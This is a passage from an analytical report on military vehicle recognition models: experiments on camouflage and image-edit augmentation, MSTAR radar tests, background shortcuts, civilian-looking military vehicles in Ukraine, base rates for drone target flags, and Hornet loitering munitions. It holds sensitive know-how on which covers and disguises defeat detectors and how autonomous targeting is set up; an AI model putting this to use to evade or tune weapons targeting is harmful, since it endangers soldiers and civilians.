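They wrote instructions for adding each type of cover while leaving the vehicle's structure and the surrounding scene unchanged. The foliage instructions produced branches, hay and moss in a ratio of 16 to 4 to 4, and the netting instructions produced ordinary nets, tarpaulins and hessian in the same ratio. They then edited the training set with two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit 2509 and Flux.2 Dev. This gave 1,080 edited pictures for each method, three times the number of originals. Each edited picture kept the class name of its original. GroundingDINO drew new boxes around the vehicles, and people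 corrected the wrong boxes and added the missing ones.

The researchers next trained detectors on mixtures of real and edited pictures. They tried five proportions, from all real to all edited, and found that one edited picture to three real ones generally worked best. To get that proportion, they used nine copies of each real photograph for every three edited versions of it. They kept the total amount of training about the same for every mixture so that no detector benefited from extra training. They then tested each detector on the real camouflaged vehicles, which had not been used to train it.

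As a cruder alternative, they laid evenly spaced black bars across the original photographs at a random angle, covering between 20 and 40 per cent of the image. The bars force the detector to identify a vehicle from only its visible parts, though they don't look like camouflage.

| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 86.6 ± 2.5 | 56.8 ± 1.8 | 54.1 ± 1.0 | 60.4 ± 3.3 | 75.4 ± 2.6 |
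| Real and 25% black bars | 87.5 ± 1.8 | 62.6 ± 1.8 | 58.6 ± 2.5 | 68.5 ± 4.2 | 71.2 ± 0.7 |
| Real and 25% Flux edits | 87.3 ± 1.6 | 61.4 ± 5.2 | 59.1 ± 3.3 | 70.4 ± 4.7 | 66.5 ± 5.7 |
| Real and 25% Qwen edits | 87.7 ± 2.3 | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 74.2 ± 1.6 | 74.8 ± 0.8 | 70.9 ± 4.6 |
| Real and 25% edits by fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 ± 3.0 | 67.5 ± 2.6 | 68.9 ± 1.4 | 74.3 ± 3.2 | 76.5 ± 6.4 |
| Real and 50% edits by fine-tuned Qwen | 85.6 ± 3.2 | 64.9 ± 2.6 | 62.9 ± 3.8 | 72.3 ± 2.6 | 79.8 ± 1.4 |

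All the scores are mAP. The number after each ± sign is the standard deviation across three training runs with different random starting values.

Adding Qwen's edits to the training pictures raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the 29.8 points lost. The score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The detector did not become noticeably worse at bare vehicles, probably because three quarters of its training pictures were still the original photographs. In Liezenga and colleagues' test, by contrast, the detector improved on aerial pictures but got worse on ground-level ones. Training only on Flux's edits lowered the scores to 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on bare ones, while training only on Qwen's edits gave 54.9 and 72.4. The detectors had apparently learned flaws that the editing models introduce and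 that real photographs don't contain.

Black bars raised the overall score to 62.6, so part of the benefit of the edits probably came from training on half-hidden vehicles rather than from realistic leaves or nets. Realism still helped, especially for foliage, where Qwen's edits led to a score 15.6 points higher than the bars did. Small flaws seem to matter less, since removing the roughly one-tenth of edited pictures with obvious faults, such as an enlarged or missing barrel, had no consistent effect.

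The best scores are probably slightly too high, because the team compared the mixtures on the same test photographs that supplied the final scores. This favours whichever mixture happened to suit those photographs. The team also used uncamouflaged validation pictures to decide which version of each detector to keep, which they acknowledge was not ideal for detectors meant to find camouflaged vehicles.

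### Preparing for a change nobody has photographed

The multi-spectral results suggest that preparing a detector for a change with poor imitations of it can make the detector worse. The team judged by eye that neither image editor, Qwen or Flux, imitated multi-spectral covers reliably, probably because general image collections contain few of them. Detectors trained on the edited pictures averaged 70.9 with Qwen and 66.5 with Flux, compared with 75.4 for detectors trained without edited pictures.

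These differences are uncertain because each rests on only three runs. The Qwen detector's shortfall of 4.5 points could be due to chance, since its runs had a standard deviation of 4.6. The Flux detector's shortfall of 8.9 points is harder to attribute to chance, but its runs had a standard deviation of 5.7. It is also unclear why black bars lowered the average to 71.2 when they made up a quarter of the training pictures, while the average was 77.3 (standard deviation 5.5) when they made up half. The poor imitations evidently didn't help and may have done some harm.

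Editing images helps a developer prepare for the enemy's next modification if someone can describe the change and the editor can draw it. In early 2024, a developer could probably have produced convincing pictures of Russian tanks under nets, but to prepare for the turtle tank, they would first have had to think of enclosing a tank in a shed-like structure.

Black bars don't require predicting the enemy's camouflage, so they could help when a prediction is wrong. Adding them to Qwen's edits left the overall score unchanged at 69.9, which means they gave no further benefit for camouflage that the editor could already draw. It is unclear whether they would compensate for a wrong prediction, because the team did not score this combination separately on multi-spectral covers.

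Once a few real photographs exist, a developer can use them to correct the imitation. Stein and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the rest of the image editor unchanged. Training requires pairs of pictures that show the same vehicle with and without its cover. No such pairs existed, so the team took 14 real photographs of vehicles under multi-spectral covers, used Qwen to remove the covers, and picked the most plausible results by hand. They then trained the editor to turn each of these edited pictures back into the real photograph.

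The fine-tuned editor raised the multi-spectral score to 76.5 when its edits made up a quarter of the training set and to 79.8 when they made up half. But at half, the score for all camouflage was 64.9, five points below Qwen's score without fine-tuning. A developer who prepares heavily for one new type of camouflage may therefore lose some accuracy on others.

Fourteen photographs were enough to make a difference. This matters because a new modification may appear in just a handful of videos during its first weeks. But the team used the photographs only to train the editor, and didn't test the simpler option of labeling them and adding them to the detector's training set. The results therefore don't show which approach works better.

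### How far the camera results apply to the front

The tested vehicles were mostly filmed from the ground at close range, whereas a reconnaissance drone films them from above, and they appear much smaller. In the earlier example, where a tank is 38 pixels long, a detector can't use the wheel spacing or the corners of the turret even on a tank without netting, so netting would remove different cues. It might also hide the vehicle completely, which rarely happened in the close-ups. The drop in performance at the front could therefore be larger or smaller than 30 points.

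The pictures with and without camouflage also show different vehicles in different places, so differences in lighting, angle and background may account for part of the 30-point drop. The team had only 303 camouflaged pictures, spread unevenly over vehicles and covers, and tested only one type of detector. Only one of the seven classes, the T-90, is a Russian design.

Most importantly, none of the covers tested was a cage. Netting is the closest equivalent because it also hides the turret behind a mesh. But a steel cage has straight bars and stands further from the hull, and a sheet-metal shell hides far more of the vehicle than any net tested. A shell would probably reduce accuracy in identifying the vehicle at least as much as the nets did, but this is a guess based on its geometry.

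Adding sensors is another way to deal with covers. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, a drone carried a heat camera, a camera that separates 25 narrow bands of colour and near-infrared light, and a third that measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. The researchers argue that no cover can suppress all three kinds of trace. Their system combined the boxes from the three cameras and scored 82.7 mAP on vehicles that filled about 0.01 to 0.03 per cent of the picture. This score is not comparable with the Dutch ones, because it requires only a 50 per cent overlap between predicted and true boxes. The system was also trained on camouflaged vehicles, so the result is not evidence that it would work on covers absent from its training data.

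### The T-72s in the MSTAR data

Researchers have studied altered vehicles with synthetic aperture radar for much longer. In the mid-1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. An aircraft recorded tanks, carriers and trucks from all sides with a radar that could separate points about 30 centimetres apart. The best-known public part of the data covers ten vehicle types, including the T-72, the T-62, the BMP-2 and a bulldozer. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) describes another part, which contains eight different T-72s.

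MSTAR's researchers already worried about targets that differed from the training data. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out that a classifier built from recorded images can handle only the situations in its reference collection. MSTAR was meant to overcome this limit with computer models that predict a vehicle's radar image and can be adjusted without retraining. To test such systems, the programme defined "extended operating conditions", in which the test images differ from the reference images in a known respect, such as the viewing angle or the vehicle's fittings.

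*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, describes an early test of how a tank's fittings affect recognition. The test used images of three T-72s recorded at an arsenal in Alabama in autumn 1995. One tank supplied the training images. Another had fuel drums on its rear, and the third lacked the training tank's side skirts.

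Their classifier compared images directly, without a neural network. For each of ten training vehicles, the researchers averaged the images into 72 templates, one for every five degrees of rotation. To identify the vehicle in a new image, the classifier subtracted each template from the image pixel by pixel, squared the differences and took their mean. It then named the vehicle whose template gave the smallest mean, or answered "unknown" if even the best match was poor.

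Missing skirts had little effect on the classifier, which named that tank correctly in 247 of 251 images and answered "unknown" in the other four. It had more difficulty with the tank carrying fuel drums, which it named correctly in 216 of 255 images and labeled "unknown" in the other 39. It never misidentified either tank as another vehicle. An "unknown" is much safer than a confident wrong answer because the analyst knows to look again.

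Coarser images made the errors more frequent and more dangerous. When the researchers reduced the resolution to one metre, the classifier recognised the tank with drums in only 94 of 255 images, answered "unknown" in 38 and gave a wrong name in the other 123. It recognised the tank without skirts in 127 of 251. Unfamiliar BMP-2s with only minor differences also did badly at this resolution, so the main cause was pixels too coarse to separate one vehicle type from another, rather than the tanks' fittings.

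Other researchers studied which parts of a radar image stay the same when a vehicle's fittings change. A vehicle's image consists largely of bright points, which appear where metal surfaces meet at angles that reflect the pulse straight back to the aircraft. Bhanu and Jones (1999), in *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, found that these points stay within about one pixel of their position and about ten per cent of their strength when the configuration changes. Two drums add some bright points at the rear and perhaps block others, but they don't move the points on the turret and the front of the hull. A classifier that compares the positions of points can still recognize the tank because only a few of them have changed.

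Bhanu and Jones built such a classifier and reported further tests two years later in *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*. They modelled one T-72 and one BMP-2, then tested on two other vehicles of each type. When the classifier had to choose between the two types, it was right up to 95.8 per cent of the time. With two more vehicle types to choose from, its best result was 94.2 per cent.

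The recognition system performed much worse when it could also label an image "unknown". In one setting it identified 143 of 197 T-72 images correctly, misidentified 4 as BMP-2s and labelled 50 unknown. It still misidentified 68 of 246 images of a BRDM-2, a scout car it had no model for, as vehicles it did have models for. Bhanu and Jones also found that different fittings were harder for the system to handle than a rotated turret.

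Some vehicles vary more than these T-72s did. Worrell, Parker and Bryant measured how much radar images differ between vehicles of the same type. For some types, the differences were significant and made recognition difficult. Storing several templates for each type instead of a single average helped. Keeping both caged and bare tanks in a training set is a similar approach.

Researchers later ran the same tests on neural networks. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), a network was trained on 996 images of four vehicle types, including a single T-72, and tested on 2,710 images of five other T-72s. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) used a similar test for older kinds of classifier. By 2025, many algorithms' performance had peaked on the popular MSTAR tests, including the one for different versions of a vehicle,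 according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ATRNet-STAR*. This progress is hard to trace exactly because researchers have devised so many test set-ups that their results often can't be compared directly (*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, 2020).

The setup with five T-72s also has a weakness, because every test image shows a T-72. A model that tended to answer "T-72" when unsure would get an excellent score, and the test could not reveal whether it also mislabelled other armoured vehicles as T-72s.

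Taken at face value, the MSTAR results suggest that small changes to a tank's fittings have a limited effect on recognition in sharp radar images. They do not establish that recognition is more reliable with radar than with a camera, because the two experiments tested different alterations and their scores measure different things. The Dutch team covered whole vehicles with nets and branches, whereas the T-72s differed by a pair of drums or a row of skirts. A fair comparison would record the same altered tanks with both sensors. The MSTAR results are also a poor basis for predicting how well models would recognise turtle tanks. Sheet metal reflects radar, so a turtle tank's shell would hide most of the bright points on the hull and turret and replace them with echoes from its own walls and corners. The effect of wire mesh would depend on the size of its openings. At the MSTAR radar's wavelength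 of about three centimetres, mesh with much smaller openings would act almost like a solid sheet, while wider openings would let part of the signal through.

### Networks that recognised the grass

By 2004, researchers had noticed another weakness in high MSTAR scores. Each image shows a vehicle in the middle of a patch of ground, and the patches differ slightly between vehicle types, so a model can use the ground as a cue, like the mud in the earlier example of the green tanks.

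In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), Mousa Shaya tested how much recognition depends on the vehicle by removing it from the images. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128-pixel training and test image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The same type of network scored 99.1 per cent with the whole image and 98.5 per cent with only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings.

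A network given the whole image may use the vehicle, the ground or both. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground each contribute to the network's output. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. All three regions are first replaced by faint noise, then restored one at a time to measure how much each raises the network's score for the correct class. The gain from a region depends on which others have already been restored. In an invented example, restoring the ground might add four points if it comes first but only one if the vehicle is already visible. A region's Shapley value is its average gain over all six possible orders.

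Across eight networks, the ground accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total. The network that depended most on the ground also had the highest MSTAR test accuracy, at 98.2 per cent, so a developer who chose a model by that score would have picked it.

Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to brightness. They calculated how strongly each vehicle stood out from the ground as 20 log₁₀(*m*ᵥ/*m*ᵍ), where *m*ᵥ and *m*ᵍ are the average brightness of the vehicle and the ground. This ratio differed between vehicle types but was nearly the same in the training and test images of any one type, so a network could use it to identify the type. The researchers then adjusted the brightness of the ground until the ratios for all types fell within the same narrow range. The networks then relied on the ground less, but the larger ones still used its texture.

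If the altered T-72s in the tests stood on the same kind of ground as the T-72 in the training set, a network could have identified them partly by the ground, and a high score would be weak evidence that it tolerates new fittings. Liu and colleagues note that most of the public MSTAR images come from the same location. Without repeating the tests with the ground removed from the images, no one can tell how much of the score depended on the tanks themselves.

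### ATRNet-STAR and the effect of a new place

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on bare soil and on sandy, stony ground. The data cover two radar bands and four viewing heights. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images includes most views twice because they appear in two coordinate systems.

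When the training and test images came from the same mixture of places, the best of ten methods identified 96.4 per cent of the vehicles correctly. The best score fell to 33.6 per cent when the methods were trained on images from the two open sites and tested on images from the city, factory and woodland. Changing the viewing direction caused a similarly large drop, with models trained on views from one sixth of the circle scoring at most 29.0 per cent on views from the rest of it. Changing the radar band had much less effect, and the best score was 89.2 per cent.

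Shaya repeated the blackout experiment on these images. With the vehicles removed, a network still scored 63.3 per cent when the places stayed the same, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. In new places, a network that saw whole images scored 22.8 per cent, while one that saw only the area around the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent. The whole-image network did worse because it relied on what it had learned about the ground in the old places. Even without the background, more than two thirds of the answers were wrong, so most of the errors must have another cause. Trees and buildings can block a vehicle's echoes or add their own. SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better, scoring 16.8 per cent on whole images.

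None of ATRNet-STAR's seven test settings changes a vehicle's fittings, so the newer data can't show whether MSTAR's mild results for drums and skirts would hold up. But the data suggest that adding two fuel drums to a tank may be a smaller problem for a radar model than parking the same tank in a factory yard.

Another of Shaya's experiments tested what happens when developers update a model for some vehicles but not others. Shaya trained networks on images from certain heights and tested them at a height missing from the training set. When that height was missing for every vehicle type and the nearest one in the set was 45 degrees away, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When Shaya added images from the missing height for most types, accuracy on the remaining few fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network mislabelled most of their images as types it had seen from that height.

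The experiment varied the viewing height, not the equipment, but a partial update to a model used in war could plausibly have the same effect. If a developer adds training pictures of caged T-72s and T-80s but none of caged T-62s, the updated model may learn to associate cages with the two newer tanks and misidentify caged T-62s more often than before.

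## Motorcycles, vans and civilian cars in military use

Since 2024, Russian units have relied more and more on motorcycles and vans, which civilians also use. A recognition model can detect and correctly classify one of these vehicles even when nothing in the image shows whether it belongs to an army. This problem doesn't arise with a T-72, even one under a net, because civilians don't drive tanks.

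### From armoured carriers to motorcycles and cars

Heavy losses were one reason for the change. In April 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russian commanders were probably trying to make up for armoured vehicles lost in the summer and early autumn of 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine. Drones were another reason, because a motorcycle has no armour but is fast and turns quickly. Ukrainska Pravda's *ISW* (2025) reports that Pavlo Shamshyn, a spokesman for Ukrainian forces in the Kharkiv area, called this crucial for avoiding drone strikes, although the engine noise also keeps the rider from hearing a drone approach.

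By then Russian troops had attacked near Bahatyr, in the Donetsk region, using only motorcycles and civilian vehicles, and the institute credited them with an advance. Euromaidan Press, however, describes a failed attack there in which Ukrainian forces reportedly destroyed 24 of 28 vehicles. This may have been a separate attack. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* reports that on 26 April Russia's Defence Ministry published footage of soldiers, probably from an airborne regiment, practising attack and defence on motorcycles. They rode in groups of two or three, according to Kyiv Independent.

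Two months later the groups were larger and better equipped. Evans, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 24, 2025*, cite findings from the Ukrainian open-source group Frontelligence Insight. A squad had six to eight motorcycles, each carrying one or two people, along with two to four portable jammers and a device that scans for drones. Russian troops also used motorcycles to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. In May a Ukrainian observer had reported that motorcyclists mainly attacked alongside armoured vehicles, but by late June they were increasingly attacking without them. This makes target recognition harder, because a tank in the frame would have drawn the operator's attention to the riders beside it.

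Nobody has published a reliable count of these vehicles. Frontelligence Insight cites internal Russian documents describing a plan to equip more than half the infantry with motorcycles, all-terrain vehicles and buggies. Another article titled *ISW*, from Euromaidan Press, collects claims from Russian military channels, including that Russia bought over 40,000 Chinese motorcycles in 2024 and that its forces have received 20,000. For 2025, one source gives a target of 120,000 motorcycles and another up to 200,000. These are claims about purchases and plans, so they don't show how many motorcycles reached the front.

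Some Russians also criticized the plans. A former instructor of Storm Z, a Russian force made up largely of convicts, said on 30 June 2025 that motorcycles were easy targets for FPV drones. The instructor added that motorcycle assaults had a higher ratio of dead to wounded than attacks on foot.

Behind the front, military and civilian vehicles have been mixed for longer and are harder to tell apart. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* shows a drone about to strike a "buhanka", a loaf-shaped van that both soldiers and civilians have driven since Soviet times. The Insider's *Roads of death* describes a Ukrainian regiment's video from June 2026 of 40 strikes in the Russian rear. Most of the vehicles in it are unarmoured supply vehicles rather than trucks.

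Some of the mixing of military and civilian vehicles is deliberate. The Insider reports that Russian forces used civilian transport to take fuel to military units, and that they disguised army Ural trucks as civilian vehicles but forgot to replace the military number plates. A guard at a checkpoint could spot the plates, but they would be unreadable in images from the drone camera in the earlier example. At a distance of one kilometre, each pixel covers 18 centimetres, so a number plate would be about three pixels wide.

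### Why a van is a harder case than a cage

A developer can teach a model to recognize caged tanks by collecting pictures of them, because an annotator can usually tell that such a picture shows a tank. But vans are subject to the concept shift described earlier, so two identical pictures of vans may need opposite labels.

When a military van looks the same as a civilian one, the annotator has to label it from other evidence, perhaps by assuming that every van in a strike video was military. That assumption may be wrong, and even if it is right, the model may learn features that the strike videos share, such as the camera angle or the colour of the road surface. The model could still score well on a validation set drawn from the same videos, because those features would be present there too.

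Some light vehicles are less ambiguous. Six motorcycles crossing a field near the front, with two riders on each, are unlikely to be civilian, but this judgement depends on their location and grouping. A single motorcycle would be only about 11 pixels long in the example above, and a rifle on the rider's back would be thinner than one pixel. The cars at Bahatyr were easier to identify, at least from close up, because families don't fit extensive anti-drone protection to their cars. A cage on a car is good evidence of military use, even though cages can make a model miss a tank.

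Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, used buses to explain the difficulty to RFE/RL. Developers who train a model on military buses don't want it to identify school buses as military too. Both kinds have a long box-shaped body, rows of windows and wheels in the same places, but they differ in paint and markings. In Ukraine, the obvious cues would be forest-green paint and the letter Z.

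An army can change those cues in an afternoon. If Russian units paint their green buses white, a model that relies on green paint will miss them. The developer could fix this by randomly recolouring the training pictures, a common technique that teaches a model to ignore colour. This does little harm for tanks, which are military whatever their colour, but it removes the main cue that separates military buses from civilian ones. A model that still finds the repainted military bus will also flag the school bus. De Cubber proposes tightly constraining the list of things a military model may target, which means accepting more misses.

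Other developers have included civilian vehicles in their models. ZIR, the Ukrainian targeting module described earlier, has civilian automobiles and minivans among its target types, according to CSIS. A class for civilian cars could help a pilot avoid them, or attack them when soldiers are inside. CSIS doesn't explain how pilots use it.

A class such as "minivan" describes a type of vehicle, not who is driving it. ZIR's developers used openly available data, which can teach a model what a minivan looks like but not which minivans are in military use. For now, the pilot has to decide that. The company is also working towards drones that find and attack targets by themselves within a set zone. With these drones, whoever chose the zone and the permitted classes would make that decision before take-off, for every minivan a drone might meet.

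### How the traffic on a road changes what a flag means

Even when military and civilian vehicles look different, the share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the mix of traffic, as in the earlier example of the withdrawn tanks. A hypothetical detector flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a road with 50 of each, it flags an average of 45 military vehicles and 2.5 civilian ones, so about 95 per cent of its flags are correct.

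If only 5 of the 100 vehicles are military and the other 95 are civilian, the detector correctly flags 4.5 vehicles on average and wrongly flags 4.75. About 49 per cent of the vehicles it flags are then military.

Odds make the reason clearer. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one (0.90 / 0.05 = 18), and

odds that a flag is military = odds that a vehicle on the road is military × 18.

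On the first road, a flag raises the odds that a vehicle is military from 1:1 to 18:1. On the second, it raises them from 1:19 to 18:19, a little worse than even. If the army switches to vans that look exactly like civilian vans, the detector must flag both at the same rate, so a flag multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 18. Whatever the threshold, a flag on a van then leaves the odds where the mix of traffic had already put them.

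A similar calculation illustrates the dilemma in De Cubber's example. It compares the first detector with a hypothetical stricter one on two roads that each carry 1,000 vehicles. The stricter detector flags only 60 per cent of military vehicles but just 1 per cent of civilian ones.

| Detector | Military vehicles on the road | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
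| Looser (90% and 5%) | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| Stricter (60% and 1%) | 500 | 300 | 5 | 98% |
| Looser (90% and 5%) | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Stricter (60% and 1%) | 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 76% |

On the road with 500 military vehicles, the looser detector finds 150 more of them but produces 20 more false alarms. On the other road, it finds 15 more military vehicles and produces 38 more false alarms. A setting that engineers chose for the front, where nearly every moving vehicle is military, could therefore be dangerous on a highway far behind it.

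Traffic on at least one such highway changed quickly. The R-280 runs 700 kilometres along the coast from Rostov-on-Don, in Russia, through occupied Mariupol and Melitopol to Crimea. The Insider quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that the road carried 11,000 vehicles a day, including 3,800 trucks, before the 2026 strike campaign. By early June it carried 6,500, including 1,100 trucks. Truck traffic had fallen by 71 per cent and other traffic by 25 per cent.

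No one has published what share of the vehicles was military, and the hypothetical detector's results depend heavily on it. If every truck was military and every other vehicle civilian, the share of its flags that were correct would have fallen from 90 to 79 per cent. If only one truck in ten was military, it would have fallen from 39 to 24 per cent. Both calculations count the army's own cars and vans as civilian.

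Official restrictions also shifted the mix of civilian and military traffic, in opposite directions. Russia closed the R-280 to military traffic in the middle weeks of May, and military vehicles moved to secondary roads, according to ACLED's *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026). This would have raised the civilian share on the highway and lowered it on the secondary roads. On 21 May, the Russian-installed head of occupied Kherson region restricted non-essential traffic on the region's part of the highway, according to Kyiv Independent. This would have lowered the civilian share there.

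Censor.NET's *Ukrainian drones turn key highway to occupied Crimea into "highway of death"*, summarising an article in The Guardian, says that the road has been almost completely closed to civilians since late May. This seems inconsistent with Brovdi's figures, which imply that 5,400 vehicles a day were not trucks. The closure may have covered only some stretches, drivers may have ignored it, or many of those vehicles may have been military. Each explanation implies a different chance that a flagged car was a legitimate target.

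### Hornet strikes on shared roads

One of the main weapons in this campaign was the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) says that Ukraine has used it since spring 2025, but Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* dates the first experimental flights to late 2025 and the first combat use to spring 2026.

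On 2 September 2026, a defence source confirmed to the military publisher Janes that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Rozouvan describes the targets as inside Russia, whereas the R-280 strikes were mostly in occupied Ukraine, so the total doesn't show how many Hornets attacked vehicles on shared roads.

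Counts of strikes on vehicles, however, don't identify which were by the Hornet, one of at least 14 types of drone that Ukraine used at this range. ACLED recorded 11 attacks on trucks, tankers and convoys in the R-280 corridor in March and 30 in April. The researcher Clément Molin, cited by The Insider, counted more than 500 strikes on trucks and other vehicles over a wider area between the start of May and 20 June.

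Shumlianskyi, relying partly on Russian examinations of wreckage, describes how the Hornet attacks. It usually flies along a road at a height of up to 200 metres. Its software identifies objects in the camera picture and shows the operator each one's type. The operator chooses a target, and the drone locks on from 300 to 500 metres away and dives by itself.

The recognition model therefore influences the operator before they decide. While the drone flies over the road at more than 100 kilometres an hour, the operator may overlook a military van that an outdated model doesn't flag, or trust the model when it labels a civilian van as military. From 500 metres at cruising speed, the drone needs 15 to 18 seconds to reach the target. From 300 metres at its top diving speed of 200 kilometres an hour, it needs about five. An operator who changes their mind must call off the attack within that time,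 which is possible only if the radio link still works and the drone accepts a command to break off.

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian programme that supports military technology, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human", though AI may help with parts of the process. The Insider reports that the Hornet drone could carry out a whole attack without a person, but that its developer leaves the final decision to the operator. This capability doesn't contradict Brave1's statement, because it doesn't show how units use the drone. Neither Brave1 nor the developer has published records of individual strikes that would let outsiders check whether a person authorized them.

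Authorisation guards against some errors, since a person can reject a prompt that labels a tractor as a tank. With an unmarked van, the operator has only the same image as the model and may be no better at telling who is inside. Other information can help, such as seeing the van leave a depot or join a military convoy, or an intelligence report. Using it takes time, and RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's method of attack could allow one person to oversee several drones at once.

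Shumlianskyi also passes on reports of Hornets that missed because the automatic lock-on didn't account for small obstacles, and of others that switched from their original target to infantry. Shumlianskyi thinks the switches suggest that soldiers in mobile air-defence teams may be on the drone's list of priority targets. An operator may equally have chosen the new target, or the tracker may have slipped from a vehicle to the people beside it. These explanations imply very different risks for civilians standing near a truck, and investigators can't tell from the wreckage which is right.

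Evidence of harm to civilians is limited and rarely identifies the weapon used. The Moscow-appointed governor of Zaporizhzhia region said on 26 November 2026 that a Ukrainian drone attack on a parking lot had killed five people and wounded three, according to Naharnet's *5 killed in drone attack in occupied Ukraine* (2026). The governor's statement didn't give the type of drone or make clear whether the dead were civilians. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones disrupt land corridor to occupied Crimea* (2026) shows a food truck that hit a mine near Berdyansk on 29 May. Ukrainian drones also drop motion-activated mines on these roads, but a mine goes off under any vehicle, so this was not a recognition error.

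United Nations figures are also inconclusive. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* cites UN statistics that include 25 people killed and 50 wounded in Russian-occupied areas, but doesn't attribute them to a particular type of drone. The UN's human rights monitors warn that information from those areas is increasingly hard to verify. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that the monitors counted at least 293 civilians killed and 1,990 injured across Ukraine in June 2026, and links the rise in casualties in the first half of the year to escalating Russian attacks.

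None of these reports connects a civilian death to a Hornet or to a mistake by its software. This is only weak evidence that no such deaths occurred, because investigators would need access to the road, the drone's video and a record of what the operator's screen showed. They are unlikely to get all three in occupied territory.

### The same model on thousands of drones

An army that puts one model on thousands of drones may also copy the same mistake to all of them. For example, two hypothetical models could each wrongly flag 5 per cent of civilian vehicles and so get the same score in testing. The first makes its errors at random. The second flags every white van of one common type, which makes up 5 per cent of civilian traffic, and no other civilian vehicles.

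Suppose that 20 drones each film every driver on the road. With the first model, every driver can expect about one false alarm. With the second, the driver of the white van gets 20 and everyone else gets none. The total is the same, but the second model puts all the risk on one group of people, who cannot know they belong to it.

Shared errors also make a second check less useful. For example, a commander might require two drones to flag a vehicle before a strike, each using a model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. If their errors are independent, both drones will flag only 0.25 per cent of civilian vehicles (0.05 × 0.05). If they make errors on the same vehicles, both will still flag 5 per cent. A different model, or a person with information from another source, would be a better check than another copy of the same software.

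Real models fall somewhere between the two. Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because one drone may film a van from behind in sunshine and another from the side at dusk. Human pilots' errors aren't fully independent either. British crews in 1944, for example, reported too many Tigers. But pilots differ in training and experience, and a pilot who learns of a mistake can avoid it on the next flight, while a model on a drone will usually repeat it until someone updates the model. With a shared model, though, a single correction can go to every drone.

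Hornets may share errors, because Perennial Autonomy developed their guidance and targeting system itself and most strikes used it. Outsiders don't know whether all 10,000 drones ran the same version, how often the company retrained the system, or how many of the system's prompts operators rejected. Russian industry sources quoted by Shumlianskyi think the makers quickly build combat experience into the design, but those sources judged mainly from wreckage.

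The software is hard to examine. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian forces took apart a captured Hornet but did not obtain the software that makes it work. Ukrainian investigators could examine the recognition code in the Russian drone that Katola describes because the code was unencrypted. Encryption protects a model from an enemy who wants to copy or deceive it, but it also prevents independent investigators from checking whether the model confuses army vans with civilian ones.

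### Islamic State's car bombs in Iraq and Syria

Islamic State wanted its military vehicles to look civilian. In *Car Bombs as Weapons of War*, Kaaman (2019) relies mainly on the group's own videos and photographs to trace how it altered its suicide car bombs between 2014 and 2019. Earlier insurgents had hidden explosives in unmodified cars, which blended into city traffic. Once Islamic State held territory with clear front lines, a lone car driving towards the enemy was obviously an attack, so the group's workshops welded steel plates to the front to protect the driver and the explosives.

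| First seen | Where | Outward appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Iraq and Syria | Steel plates on the front |
| About September 2015 | Northern Iraq | Plates and bodywork in desert tan |
| Late 2016 | Eastern Mosul | Armour in white, and sometimes grey or black, like local cars |
| Early 2017 | Western Mosul | Black paint imitating a windscreen, grille and wheels on the armour |
| April 2017 | Near Tabqa, Syria | Armour inside the vehicle, with almost nothing visible outside |
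| November 2018 | Hajin area, Syria | Explosives mounted openly above the windscreen |

In an interview with Musings on Iraq (2019), Kaaman said the civilian-looking designs were meant to make the vehicles harder for coalition aircraft and ground troops to identify. A few more seconds of doubt could give the driver time to reach the target. Kaaman doesn't measure how often the disguise worked, and the study doesn't test recognition software, so any effect on a model is an inference.

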